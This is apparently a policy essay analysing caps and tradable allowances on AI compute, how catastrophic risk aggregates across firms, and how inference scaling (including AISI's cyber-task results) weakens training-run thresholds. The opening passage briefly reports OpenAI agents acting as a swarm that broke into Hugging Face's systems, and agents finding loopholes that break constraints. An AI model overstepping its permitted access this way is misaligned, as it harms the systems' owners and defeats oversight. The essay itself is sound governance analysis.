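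It may also be hard to tell when a model is harmless. Osogami argues that people can make sure any single action by an agent is safe, but can't be confident about a sequence of thousands or millions of actions. He also considers what happens when several people run the same agent at once, perhaps without knowing about each other. The more agents are running, the more likely it is that one finds a loophole that lets it complete its task while breaking an important constraint. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were a swarm, so testing one agent alone might not have revealed what they would do together. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so a million attempts by copies are less likely to find a loophole than a million independent attempts.

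Some catastrophes would require many more copies of a model than others. The largest-run view relies on a dangerous model being easy to copy, but only copying the file takes almost no resources, and each running copy needs compute. A thief with a thousand H100-equivalents could run perhaps 10,000 copies of the 100-billion-parameter model. That is more than enough to help with a biological weapon, which might need only one copy and a patient user, but far too few to outnumber humanity. Even all the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 could have run only 160 million copies, equal to about 2% of the world's population.

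A superintelligence like the one Bostrom imagined might again need only a few copies, because each could do what no number of people could. The copies argument is therefore strongest for AI systems roughly as capable as people. If AI passes through that stage quickly, the number of chips in the world may affect risk more by speeding up AI progress than by allowing more copies to run.

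## What one trade does to risk under each view

Whether a sale of allowances makes people less safe depends on how risk combines across firms. Suppose a cap fixes total compute at C, divided among firms so that firm i holds c_i. A sale changes the buyer's and seller's holdings but not C.

Here, a firm's holdings are the compute it can use, which may differ from what it owns. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use a large part of Google's compute because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other work. For simplicity, we assume for now that each firm puts all its holdings into one training run, so the firm with the most compute trains the largest model.

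### Four ways for risk to add up

Most of the disagreement comes down to which of these four functions is closest to the truth:

- Risk rises with the largest holding: R = g(max c_i).
- Risk rises with the total: R = g(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n).
- Each firm adds a risk of its own that grows faster than its holding: R = f(c_1) + f(c_2) + … + f(c_n), where f is convex, meaning that each extra unit adds more risk than the one before. Squaring is an example.
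- Risk rises with the number of firms that hold at least a dangerous amount d: R = g(number of firms with c_i ≥ d).

The function g can be anything that goes up when the quantity in brackets goes up.

On the largest-run view, risk depends on the largest holding. In Karnofsky's argument about copies, it depends on the total, since he counts AI systems regardless of who runs them. For people who worry about the spread of dangerous abilities, it depends on the number of firms above the danger level. The argument about research speed is harder to place. If a laboratory with twice the chips is more than twice as likely to set off a runaway, a convex function describes the risk well, but if laboratories learn quickly from each other's results, the total may matter more.

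Economists have drawn a similar contrast for public goods, which everyone enjoys no matter who provides them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of what each person provides. One alternative he described is a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts, as when anyone's effort might win a single, overwhelmingly important prize. Another is a weakest-link rule, under which only the smallest counts, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain.

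Catastrophic risk is a public bad, so the largest-run view is a best-shot rule for harm, meaning that the largest run sets the risk for everyone. If one firm's carelessness is enough to cause a catastrophe, the view is also a weakest-link rule for safety, because everyone's safety is limited by the least careful firm.

Hirshleifer showed that people's tendency to contribute too little to a public good is milder under a weakest-link rule than when contributions are added together, and worse under a best-shot rule. This is only slightly encouraging for AI, because someone who contributes too little in the weakest-link case saves only the effort, while an AI company that neglects safety might win the market. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) explains that cooperation is harder when an actor can gain by working against everyone else's interest.

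### Ten firms and one buyer

Suppose ten firms hold 10 units each, and one of them buys 5 units from each of six others. The buyer now has 40 units, the six sellers have 5 each, and the remaining three firms still have 10 each. The Plan A quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* would let owners trade permits freely, so it would presumably allow this trade.

| What risk depends on | Before | After | The trade is |
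|---|---|---|---|
| Largest holding | 10 | 40 | dangerous |
| Total | 100 | 100 | neutral |
| Sum of squared holdings | 1,000 | 2,050 | dangerous |
| Number of firms with at least 8 units | 10 | 4 | protective |

The holdings add up to 100, so they are also percentages, and the sum of their squares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The US Department of Justice uses this index to judge mergers. The Department considers a market highly concentrated above 1,800 and treats a rise of more than 100 points as significant. If the firms' market shares matched their shares of compute, this purchase would raise the index by 1,050 points, and a competition authority might object to it even without any concern about catastrophes.

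Squaring is an arbitrary choice, and a different power gives a very different answer. If each firm's risk grows with its holding to the power 1.1, the trade raises total risk by only 4%. If it grows with the cube of the holding, the trade raises total risk almost sevenfold, and the buyer accounts for 94% of it. The two views are therefore ends of a scale, where only the total matters at a power of 1 and the largest holding matters more as the power rises, until the other firms add almost nothing. Two people who agree that every firm adds some risk can still disagree about whether the total or the largest holding matters more, because one thinks risk rises much more steeply with a firm's holding than the other does.

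The result for the number of dangerous firms is fragile too, because it depends on where the danger level lies. If the level is 8 units, the trade reduces the number. If it is 5, the trade makes no difference, since all ten firms reach that level before and after. If it is 12, the trade raises the number from zero to one, because only the buyer reaches that level, and only after the trade. Someone who worries about spread therefore can't judge a sale without a rough idea of how much compute is dangerous.

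The danger level also falls over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the full draft treaty from MIRI's team, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Suppose the danger level is 24 units today and will be 8 units in a year. Without the trade, no firm is dangerous today, but all ten will be in a year. With the trade, one firm is dangerous today, but only four will be in a year.

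### When concentrating compute can't reduce risk

A sale between two firms concentrates compute if the buyer ends up with more than the seller had at the start. If the buyer ends up with less, the sale makes holdings more equal, and if the two amounts are the same, the firms have only swapped places. In the example, the buyer had 15 units after its first purchase and the seller had started with 10, so that purchase concentrated compute, as did the other five.

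A function is Schur-convex if it never falls when its inputs become more unequal and their total stays the same. So if risk is a Schur-convex function of holdings, a trade that concentrates holdings never lowers risk.

The largest holding, the total and the sum of any convex function of the holdings are all Schur-convex, so none of them falls when a smaller holder sells to a larger one. For example, if a firm with 5 units sells one to a firm with 40, the seller's square falls from 25 to 16 and the buyer's rises from 1,600 to 1,681, so the sum of squares rises by 72.

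If risk is Schur-convex, a trade that spreads holdings also never raises it. Whenever risk isn't Schur-convex, at least one concentrating trade lowers it, as the example shows for the number of firms above the danger level.

Under the largest-run view, a sale that concentrates compute never lowers risk, but it doesn't always raise it. If one firm has 40 units, a firm with 10 could buy 5 more from a third firm without changing the largest holding. A regulator who held this view could ignore that sale and would only need to review purchases that produced a new maximum. A regulator who thought risk grew with the square of each holding would have to consider every concentrating sale, however small the firms.

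Comparing the allocations before and after several simultaneous sales means ranking the firms by their holdings and adding up the holdings of the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. The new allocation is more concentrated if every sum is at least as large as before. In the ten-firm example, the top firm has 40 units instead of 10, the top two have 50 instead of 20, and the top five have 75 instead of 50.

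Some sets of sales don't pass this test in either direction. Suppose two firms have 6 units each and a third has none, and one of the large firms sells 2 units to each of the others. The holdings change from 6, 6 and 0 to 8, 2 and 2. The largest holding rises from 6 to 8, but the two largest combined fall from 12 to 10. The sum of squares is 72 both times, while the sum of cubes rises from 432 to 528. A regulator who knows only that risk is Schur-convex can't tell whether these sales raise it, and would have to know the shape of the curve.

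Anthropic's deal to rent about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI, now SpaceXAI, is a milder example than that of the ten firms. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Moving 300,000 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would leave the total and the largest holding unchanged, raise the sum of squares by about 6%, and reduce the number of these laboratories with at least half a million from five to four. However, Epoch AI's 90% range for Anthropic goes up to 1.7 million. If the true figure was near that, the deal could have made Anthropic the largest of the five, and outsiders might not have been able to tell.

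The condition fails if each extra unit adds less risk than the one before. If risk grew with the square root of each holding, the ten-firm trade would lower it from 31.6 to 29.2. The diminishing returns in scaling laws make this plausible. The true curve may well be S-shaped: flat while a model lacks a dangerous capability, steep around the point where it gains it, and flatter afterward. Concentrating compute would then be most dangerous when it moves a firm from the first flat part past the steep part. If all ten firms are already past the steep part, moving some of them back down the curve may reduce risk by more than one firm's growth adds.

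*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* (Williams, 2002) compares ordinary tradable permits with fixed quotas and with prices such as taxes. It finds that fixed quotas may be more efficient than tradable permits if the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes, and that tradable permits are never the most efficient of the three if the benefit of cutting one good doesn't depend on the quantity of the others. That second condition holds if each firm poses a separate convex risk, because the harm from one firm's extra compute doesn't depend on how much the other firms have. If only the total matters, a unit at one firm is a perfect substitute for a unit at another, and the usual case for trading applies. Williams weighed costs as well as benefits, though, so the result doesn't imply that every trade would do harm.

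### When a large firm sells to many small ones

Now suppose the firm with 40 units sells 5 to each of the six firms with 5, so that all ten have 10 units again. The largest holding falls from 40 to 10, and the sum of squared holdings falls from 2,050 to 1,000. The total stays at 100, but the number of firms with at least 8 units rises from four to ten.

All seven firms gain from these sales, because the seller values the money more than the compute and the buyers value the compute more than the money. Any loss falls on people outside the deal, such as the possible victims of a biological weapon. Suppose each firm above the danger level has an independent 1% chance per year of letting someone make such a weapon. The chance that at least one firm does so is 3.9% a year with four firms and 9.6% with ten. Bystanders also bear the risk when one firm buys up everyone's compute, but then the danger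 comes from what a single very large model might do.

Spread depends on how many buyers reach the danger level, which can be far fewer than the total number of buyers. If the large firm sold all 40 of its units in lots of 2 to twenty new firms, the number of firms with at least 8 units would fall from four to three. Small sales like these would not increase spread unless the buyers could work together or the danger level fell to 2 units.

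On the largest-run view, selling allowances to small firms makes everyone safer because nobody can do a 40-unit run any more. But the sale doesn't undo a run that has already happened. A laboratory could buy up allowances, train a very large model, and then sell the allowances again. If someone then stole the model or the laboratory released it, ten firms would have plenty of compute to run it. The two trades together would be worse than either alone, but a regulator who compared only the first and last days would see allowances spread as evenly as before.

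### How far a cap on the total limits one run

A cap on total compute puts some limit on the largest run, because no run can use more compute than the total (max c_i ≤ C). This holds even if several firms pool their allowances for a run larger than any of them could manage alone.

The limit is very loose. If chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, as AI 2027 assumes, a million H100-equivalents perform

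10^6 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP

in a year at 16-bit precision. That is more than ten thousand times the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty. It is also about 25 times the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. Forty percent is optimistic, since Reflection achieved about 13% in pre-training Beam, but at that rate the million chips would still perform 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

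A cap of one million H100-equivalents would be drastic, at about a sixteenth of what was in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. But a government that limited only total compute would have to cap the whole world at about 80 H100-equivalents to keep every possible training run below 10^24 FLOP a year.

Choosing a period shorter than a year doesn't help much. Epoch AI has estimated that training runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because a developer could do better by starting later with better chips and algorithms. Nine months on a million H100-equivalents still comes to about 9 × 10^27 FLOP.

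The cap also becomes looser as the number of firms grows. With ten firms and 100 units, the largest holding can range from 10, if they share equally, to 100, if one buys everything. With a thousand firms, the largest possible holding is a thousand times the equal share. Starting with small, equal allowances therefore doesn't prevent a dangerous run if firms can trade freely, though a regulator may think it does.

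A limit on each holder works much better. The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size, running at 50% of peak 8-bit speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The treaty would also bar owners from linking small clusters to get around the limit, and larger clusters would have to be in monitored facilities. With these controls and a separate ban on large runs, the treaty can be lenient about who owns the chips, and it would presume approval for sales within and between member countries.

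### Saving allowances for later

If firms can save unused allowances, the limit on one run loosens further. Suppose each of the ten firms may use 10 units of compute a year. A firm that uses nothing for three years could use 40 units in the fourth, as much as the buyer in the ten-firm example, without buying any allowances. If all ten firms saved for three years and nine then sold all their allowances to the tenth, it could use 400 units in the fourth year, under a cap meant to limit the whole industry to 100 units a year.

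The firm could also have run its chips for all four years without saving any allowances, but a run of that length would be obsolete before it finished. Saving lets a firm use several years' compute in a few months. The firm would still need enough chips, owned or rented, so a cap on the stock of chips would prevent this unless leaving a chip unused one year entitled its owner to an extra one the next.

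Williams's results suggest that governments should let allowances be saved for later use when they cover a stock pollutant, but not when they cover a flow pollutant. The harm from a stock pollutant such as carbon dioxide depends on how much has built up over many years, so a ton emitted this year does about as much harm as a ton emitted next year. The harm from a flow pollutant depends on how much people emit at the time.

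Compute looks mostly like a flow pollutant on both views, because the size of a training run depends on the compute available over a few months, and the number of AI copies at work depends on the compute in use at that moment. Someone who is indifferent to trading could therefore still worry about saving. A sale between firms leaves the total compute in use that year unchanged, but if several firms save allowances and use them in the same later year, that year's total rises. Research is a partial exception, since discoveries accumulate and an experiment done this year may be worth about as much as one done next year.

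### Who buys, and what for

These results all assume that firms of the same size are equally dangerous, but one buyer may keep its models secure and test them carefully while another does neither. One way to include this is to multiply the buyer's risk by a weight w, where w = 1 means that it is as dangerous as any other firm of its size. With squared holdings, the ten-firm trade changes risk from 900 + 100w to 450 + 1,600w. The trade therefore reduces risk if w is below 0.3, meaning that the buyer is less than 30% as dangerous as the other firms would be at the same size. If risk instead grows in proportion to holdings, the trade reduces risk whenever the buyer is safer than the sellers, so the trade is no longer neutral under the total-compute view. Every large laboratory will claim to be safer than the others, and a regulator would need good evidence to judge those claims.

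A trade can also change how carefully firms behave. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model called Racing to the Precipice, in which firms compete to be the first to develop transformative AI. More safety means slower progress, so every firm is tempted to cut safety to improve its chances, which pushes the others to do the same. Ten firms with 10 units each would be under great pressure to do this, because any firm that took extra care would fall behind. A firm that increased its holding to 40 units by buying allowances could slow down and still be ahead of rivals with 10. The purchase might then reduce risk even though it quadrupled the largest holding. However, the firm might use its lead to go faster instead of taking more care.

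Firms don't put all their compute into one run, so the size of a firm's largest training run depends on both its holding and the share it uses for that run. A firm that uses a tenth of its 40 units for its largest run has a 4-unit run, which is smaller than that of a firm that puts all of its 5 units into one run. The low shares that Denain and Wu found for final training runs suggest that the share matters a lot in practice.

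Large holdings can support many runs of moderate size. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site to be able to do more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. A laboratory that bought allowances to do many runs of this size might not train a larger model.

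Once a laboratory has the allowances and the chips, it can switch them from serving customers or running small experiments to one large training run without buying anything more. A regulator who approved the purchase because the chips were meant for customers would have no further sale to review if the laboratory changed its mind.

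## Whether running a model longer can replace training a bigger one

The case for a per-run ceiling rests on the assumption that developers can't get a bigger model's abilities without training one. But they might be able to do so by training a smaller model and using more compute to run it. If this works well enough, a limit on training runs misses much of the danger, and the case for limiting total compute is stronger. If it works well only for models that already took a great deal of compute to train, limiting the largest run still makes sense.

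### How extra inference helps

A language model writes one token at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each. The simplest way to use more compute on a problem is therefore to let the model write more before it answers, so that it can work through intermediate steps and revisit its mistakes. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares training a model to improving a person's intuition, and running it longer to giving that person time to think methodically.

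A user can also run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best attempt. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call longer reasoning sequential scaling and repeated attempts parallel scaling. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

On the same 50-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 200 attempts, so with 500 attempts it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. That is higher than the 60% chance that a model with 99% accuracy per step has in a single attempt.

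Checking each step greatly reduces the compute the weaker model needs. It takes about 9,700 steps on average to complete the task once without an error if mistakes are detected only at the end of an attempt, but about 56 if the model can check each step and redo the ones that fail.

Without a way to check the answers, someone still has to pick out the successful attempt. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that this limited the value of repeated attempts, because models often produced a right answer but failed to choose it.

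Some problems also remain unsolved however many times a model tries. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, point out that the formula exaggerates the benefit of repeated attempts if p is an average over problems of different difficulty. Suppose a model always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts 99.9% after ten attempts, but the model will still solve exactly half. Further inference is wasted once the model reaches this plateau. Much of the disagreement about training thresholds is about where the plateaus are.

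### Ord's argument and the exchange rate

Ord argues that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times more inference. The smaller training run would be at the strict limit in the draft treaty from MIRI's team, and the larger would be ten times California's threshold.

For an answer that would normally take 1,000 tokens, ten thousand times more inference is 10 million tokens, which evaluators now use quite often. Nobody would have to do this for every question, and Ord worries that someone could do it for a few tasks that matter a lot.

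The argument depends on an exchange rate between the two kinds of compute, which goes back to Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Writing for Epoch AI in 2023, they compared five techniques for trading one kind against the other, and concluded that each could save about one order of magnitude of training compute in return for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of inference. In the first version of his argument, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, drew on their work for a rule of thumb:

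effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

If each order of magnitude of inference compute counts as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute, four count as 2.8. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then be equivalent to one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 10^27 in Ord's example. The 0.7 is a rough middle value from Ord's range of 0.5 to 1, so the equivalent could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

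Villalobos and Atkinson expected that running a model longer could replace only a limited amount of training compute. They thought most single techniques would save about one order of magnitude of training compute, and a combination would save two or three at most. They made an exception for tasks where a computer can check an answer easily and a failed attempt does little harm. They thought six extra orders of magnitude of inference compute could be useful for these tasks and could replace three of training compute. They mentioned hacking as a possible example, so limits on training may be less effective at preventing cyberattacks.

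Ord similarly cautions that many techniques reach a plateau where more compute stops helping, so the GPT-4-level model in his own example might be unable to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase. But he adds that companies are finding ways to use more compute before reaching a plateau. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

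Ord's claims became more cautious during 2025. In February he wrote that more inference in deployment would "derail" governance by training thresholds, but by October he wrote only that it might undermine such governance. In the later version he says that thresholds need not be abandoned, because models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable models will probably still be among them.

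### Measuring the exchange rate

Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument on public data in August 2026. He matched the testing firm Artificial Analysis's data on models' benchmark scores and token use with Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute. His main analysis covers four benchmarks: science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), difficult expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, he sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this within groups of models with similar training compute, and within groups released in the same half-year.

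Extra tokens had diminishing returns in every release period. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. The best results needed both a large training run and a lot of inference, which supports the largest-run view.

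Ruiloba Portilla estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, which matches Ord's 0.7 almost exactly (1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.71). But Ruiloba Portilla's own figures imply a smaller increase, of about 1.2 orders of magnitude. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, while 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25. Perhaps he misread 14 as 1.4 orders of magnitude.

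The increase is smaller in FLOP than in tokens, because a smaller model does fewer operations per token. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a standard method for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute, parameter count grows roughly with the square root of that compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third of the parameters, so 14 times the tokens would take only 4.6 times the compute, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude more.

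Real models don't always follow the recipe. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. At those sizes, generating 14 times the tokens with the smaller model would take about ten times the inference compute, or one order of magnitude more. So the increase in inference compute needed at this point on this benchmark was probably between 0.7 and 1 orders of magnitude, which makes inference a better replacement for training than Ruiloba Portilla concluded.

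None of these figures deserves much weight. They come from one score on one benchmark, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate. The models compared also differ in much more than training compute. A model usually writes a million tokens because its developer trained it to reason at length, and the developer may have improved it in other ways too.

In *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026), researchers at Huawei and the University of Waterloo avoided this problem by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. They stopped training early and gave the unfinished model more inference compute, for example by sampling several answers. In the best case, this saved 92% of the training compute with no loss of accuracy. That is a factor of 12.5, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, about what Villalobos and Atkinson expected from one technique, though a typical saving would be smaller.

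A developer may get more from inference by planning for it before training. Roberts and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 106 models to find the best use of a fixed amount of training compute when users will run the model many times on each problem. They found that it was best to train a much smaller model on much more text than the Chinchilla recipe recommends, because a smaller model can make more attempts with the same inference compute. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were easy, so the result may not hold for frontier models. If it does, a company just below a per-run ceiling could get more out of its permitted training compute by designing the model for heavy inference.

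### What happens when frontier models get bigger budgets

The best experiments come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI gave the same models larger and larger token budgets, rather than comparing different models' scores. *More compute, more capability* (AISI, 2026) describes the results, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

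The main experiment used six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten separate runs at every task, with a limit of 5–30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. When a run became too long for the model to handle at once, it summarised the earlier part and continued. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and was told whether each one was right in only half the runs.

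The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget evaluators typically use and AISI's limit. The last column converts this to a gain per tenfold increase in tokens, because the token budgets grew by very different factors.

| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
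| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little left to gain. For TerminalBench, this is mainly because the token budget barely increased. All six models' scores were still rising when the tokens ran out, although the estimate of 9 points per tenfold increase in budget is extrapolated from a much smaller increase. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain, because AISI used only 12 problems.

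HealthBench scores hardly changed even though the budget rose by a factor of 625. AISI suggests that extra inference helps most where a model can check its work, for example by running a program, and little where feedback is weak or missing. Consistent with this, letting a model answer Humanity's Last Exam questions repeatedly added 25 points if it was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 if it wasn't.

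The hacking results matter more for catastrophic risk. AISI tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a practice system to find hidden text. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some took as many as 50 million.

AISI also estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the horizon on cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Testing with only the smaller budget would therefore have greatly underestimated what these models could do on cyber tasks.

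Large token budgets aren't expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out, in reply to Ord, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability also tends to fall quickly.

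AISI's cyber results seem to conflict with the plateaus in Ruiloba Portilla's data. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. Returns diminished, since each gain required twice as large an increase in the budget as the last, but diminishing returns need not end in a plateau. The two studies also used different kinds of task. Most of Ruiloba Portilla's benchmarks consist of questions that take a model thousands of tokens each, and a model can do only a limited amount of useful thinking about a multiple-choice question. An attack on a computer network, by contrast, has many steps and gives the attacker feedback along the way.

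Long runs eventually become inefficient. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gave four commercial agents up to 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. The agents' solutions kept improving throughout. At first, some agents improved faster than they would have by starting afresh many times and keeping the best result, but by the end all of them were improving more slowly than that. Someone with a very large budget would then do better to divide it among several runs.

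### Better models get more from the same tokens

Economists call two things substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if more of one makes the other more useful. Training and inference seem to be both, as Ord's rule implies. Written without logarithms, the rule multiplies training compute by the increase in inference raised to the power 0.7, so ten times the inference is worth five times the training compute. That is like adding 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a hundred times as much to one trained with 10^26. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* makes the same point, since more training lets a model do the same work with less inference.

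The AISI data suggest that the complementarity is stronger than in Ord's rule. The models released since November 2025 kept gaining from large budgets on cyber tasks, while older ones gained less. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models stopped improving earlier than most of the newer ones. For cyber models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

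A simulated attack on a company network gives some idea of how much inference an old model would need to catch up with a newer one. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the attack's 32 steps with 10 million tokens. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the token budget tenfold improved results by up to 59%. If GPT-4o gained 59% from every tenfold increase, it would need about 60 billion tokens per attempt to match Opus 4.6's result with 10 million. It would probably need far more, because 59% was the largest gain AISI saw, and each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps rather than the same percentage.

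However, newer models differ from older ones in more than training compute. Their developers also had better algorithms and data, and trained them to work as agents over long periods. The AISI results show that newer models gain more from extra inference, but the cause might be a skill that a developer could teach to a model of modest size. If so, a limit on the size of training runs wouldn't prevent models from learning it.

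Comparisons within one family of models are more informative about size, but their results are mixed. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released on the same day, and found that the larger one scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. The larger model also gained five times as much from each increase in tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test of agents. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on hard benchmarks, the ones that matter if the dangerous tasks are hard.

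Liu and colleagues found that running a model longer came closer to replacing a bigger one. They gave four Qwen3.5 models of different sizes 50 million tokens each for the shape-packing problem. The largest led throughout, but its lead over the smallest shrank. Based on their Elo ratings, it would have beaten the smallest about 95% of the time at 500,000 tokens and about 81% at 50 million. The best solutions of all four models were of similar quality. But this is one puzzle with an automatic score, and the models' sizes are misleading. The smallest model uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, while the largest uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion, so the smallest takes more compute to run and may not have taken much less to train.

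### What this does to a ceiling and to a cap

These results mean that a model trained just below a per-run ceiling can sometimes perform like one trained well above it. The gap is probably about one order of magnitude of training compute on many tasks, perhaps two or three where answers are easy to check, and close to zero where extra inference doesn't help. A regulator could allow for this by setting the ceiling lower. If the danger begins with models trained at 10^26 FLOP, a ceiling of 10^24 would leave a margin of two orders of magnitude. The lower ceiling would also stop many more training runs that are harmless, and the margin might still be too small for hacking.

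*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that developers can combine a training run below the threshold with a lot of inference and match the best models without facing the stricter rules. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 and was trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold.

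DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence that inference replaced training, because o1 also reasons at length before it answers, so comparing the two doesn't isolate what inference adds. R1 does show that a model below the EU's threshold can equal a leading one, which is a problem for the threshold whatever the cause. R1 would still have exceeded the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

Caparelli Piochi would keep training thresholds but add rules about inference. Developers would declare the most reasoning a user can request, test the model for dangerous abilities at that level, and keep records of its reasoning in high-risk uses. The testing rule is the most useful, since AISI's results show how much a test with a small inference budget can miss. But none of these rules could limit what people do with an open-weight model, because they can run it on their own chips for as long as they like. Ord sees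 a deeper difficulty, which is that a threshold that included inference would have to regulate how people use dangerous objects, rather than the objects themselves as training thresholds do.

If inference can replace training, total compute is a better thing to limit than the largest training run for activities that need a lot of inference on many tasks. A company under a per-run ceiling could buy tradable allowances, run its permitted model for longer on everything it does, and recover some of the ability it lost to the ceiling. Only a limit on total compute, or on how many allowances the company can hold, would restrict this.

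A cap on total compute would do little to weaken an attack on a single target, however. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, processing 50 million tokens takes at most about 10^19 FLOP. That is a ten-millionth of a 10^26 training run, and one H100-equivalent running at 10% of its peak speed could do it in 28 hours. The compute needed is probably much lower, because agents mostly reread text they have already processed. In the runs that Liu and colleagues studied, only 3–5% of the tokens were new. Any plausible cap would leave an attacker with that much compute, though it would limit how many targets they could attack at once.

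More inference may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested models on separate offensive and defensive benchmarks and found that success at offensive tasks rose steadily with spending. On defensive tasks, which involved investigating records of an attack, the best models nearly reached their best performance within about 20 tool calls. If this holds more widely, plentiful inference is riskier than a general benchmark would suggest.

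Running a model longer may help less with biological weapons than with cyberattacks. A hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked and try again, but someone trying to make a pathogen would have to do slow, costly experiments to find out whether the model's advice was any good. Extra tokens made almost no difference on HealthBench, which has the same lack of feedback, though it doesn't test weapons knowledge. A limit on training runs may therefore work better against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. Ord partly disagrees because he thinks more inference would bring more models up to the level needed for a few dangerous questions.

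### A test that would settle more of this

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would distinguish the two views. Researchers would take several models with known training compute, from perhaps 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP, and give them all the same further training in long reasoning and tool use. Without that step, an old model might fail only because it had not been trained to use a large token budget. The researchers would then test each model on hacking and weapons-relevant knowledge, with budgets from a few thousand to several billion tokens per task, and count the inference in FLOP. They would run each test both with and without a reliable way to check answers.

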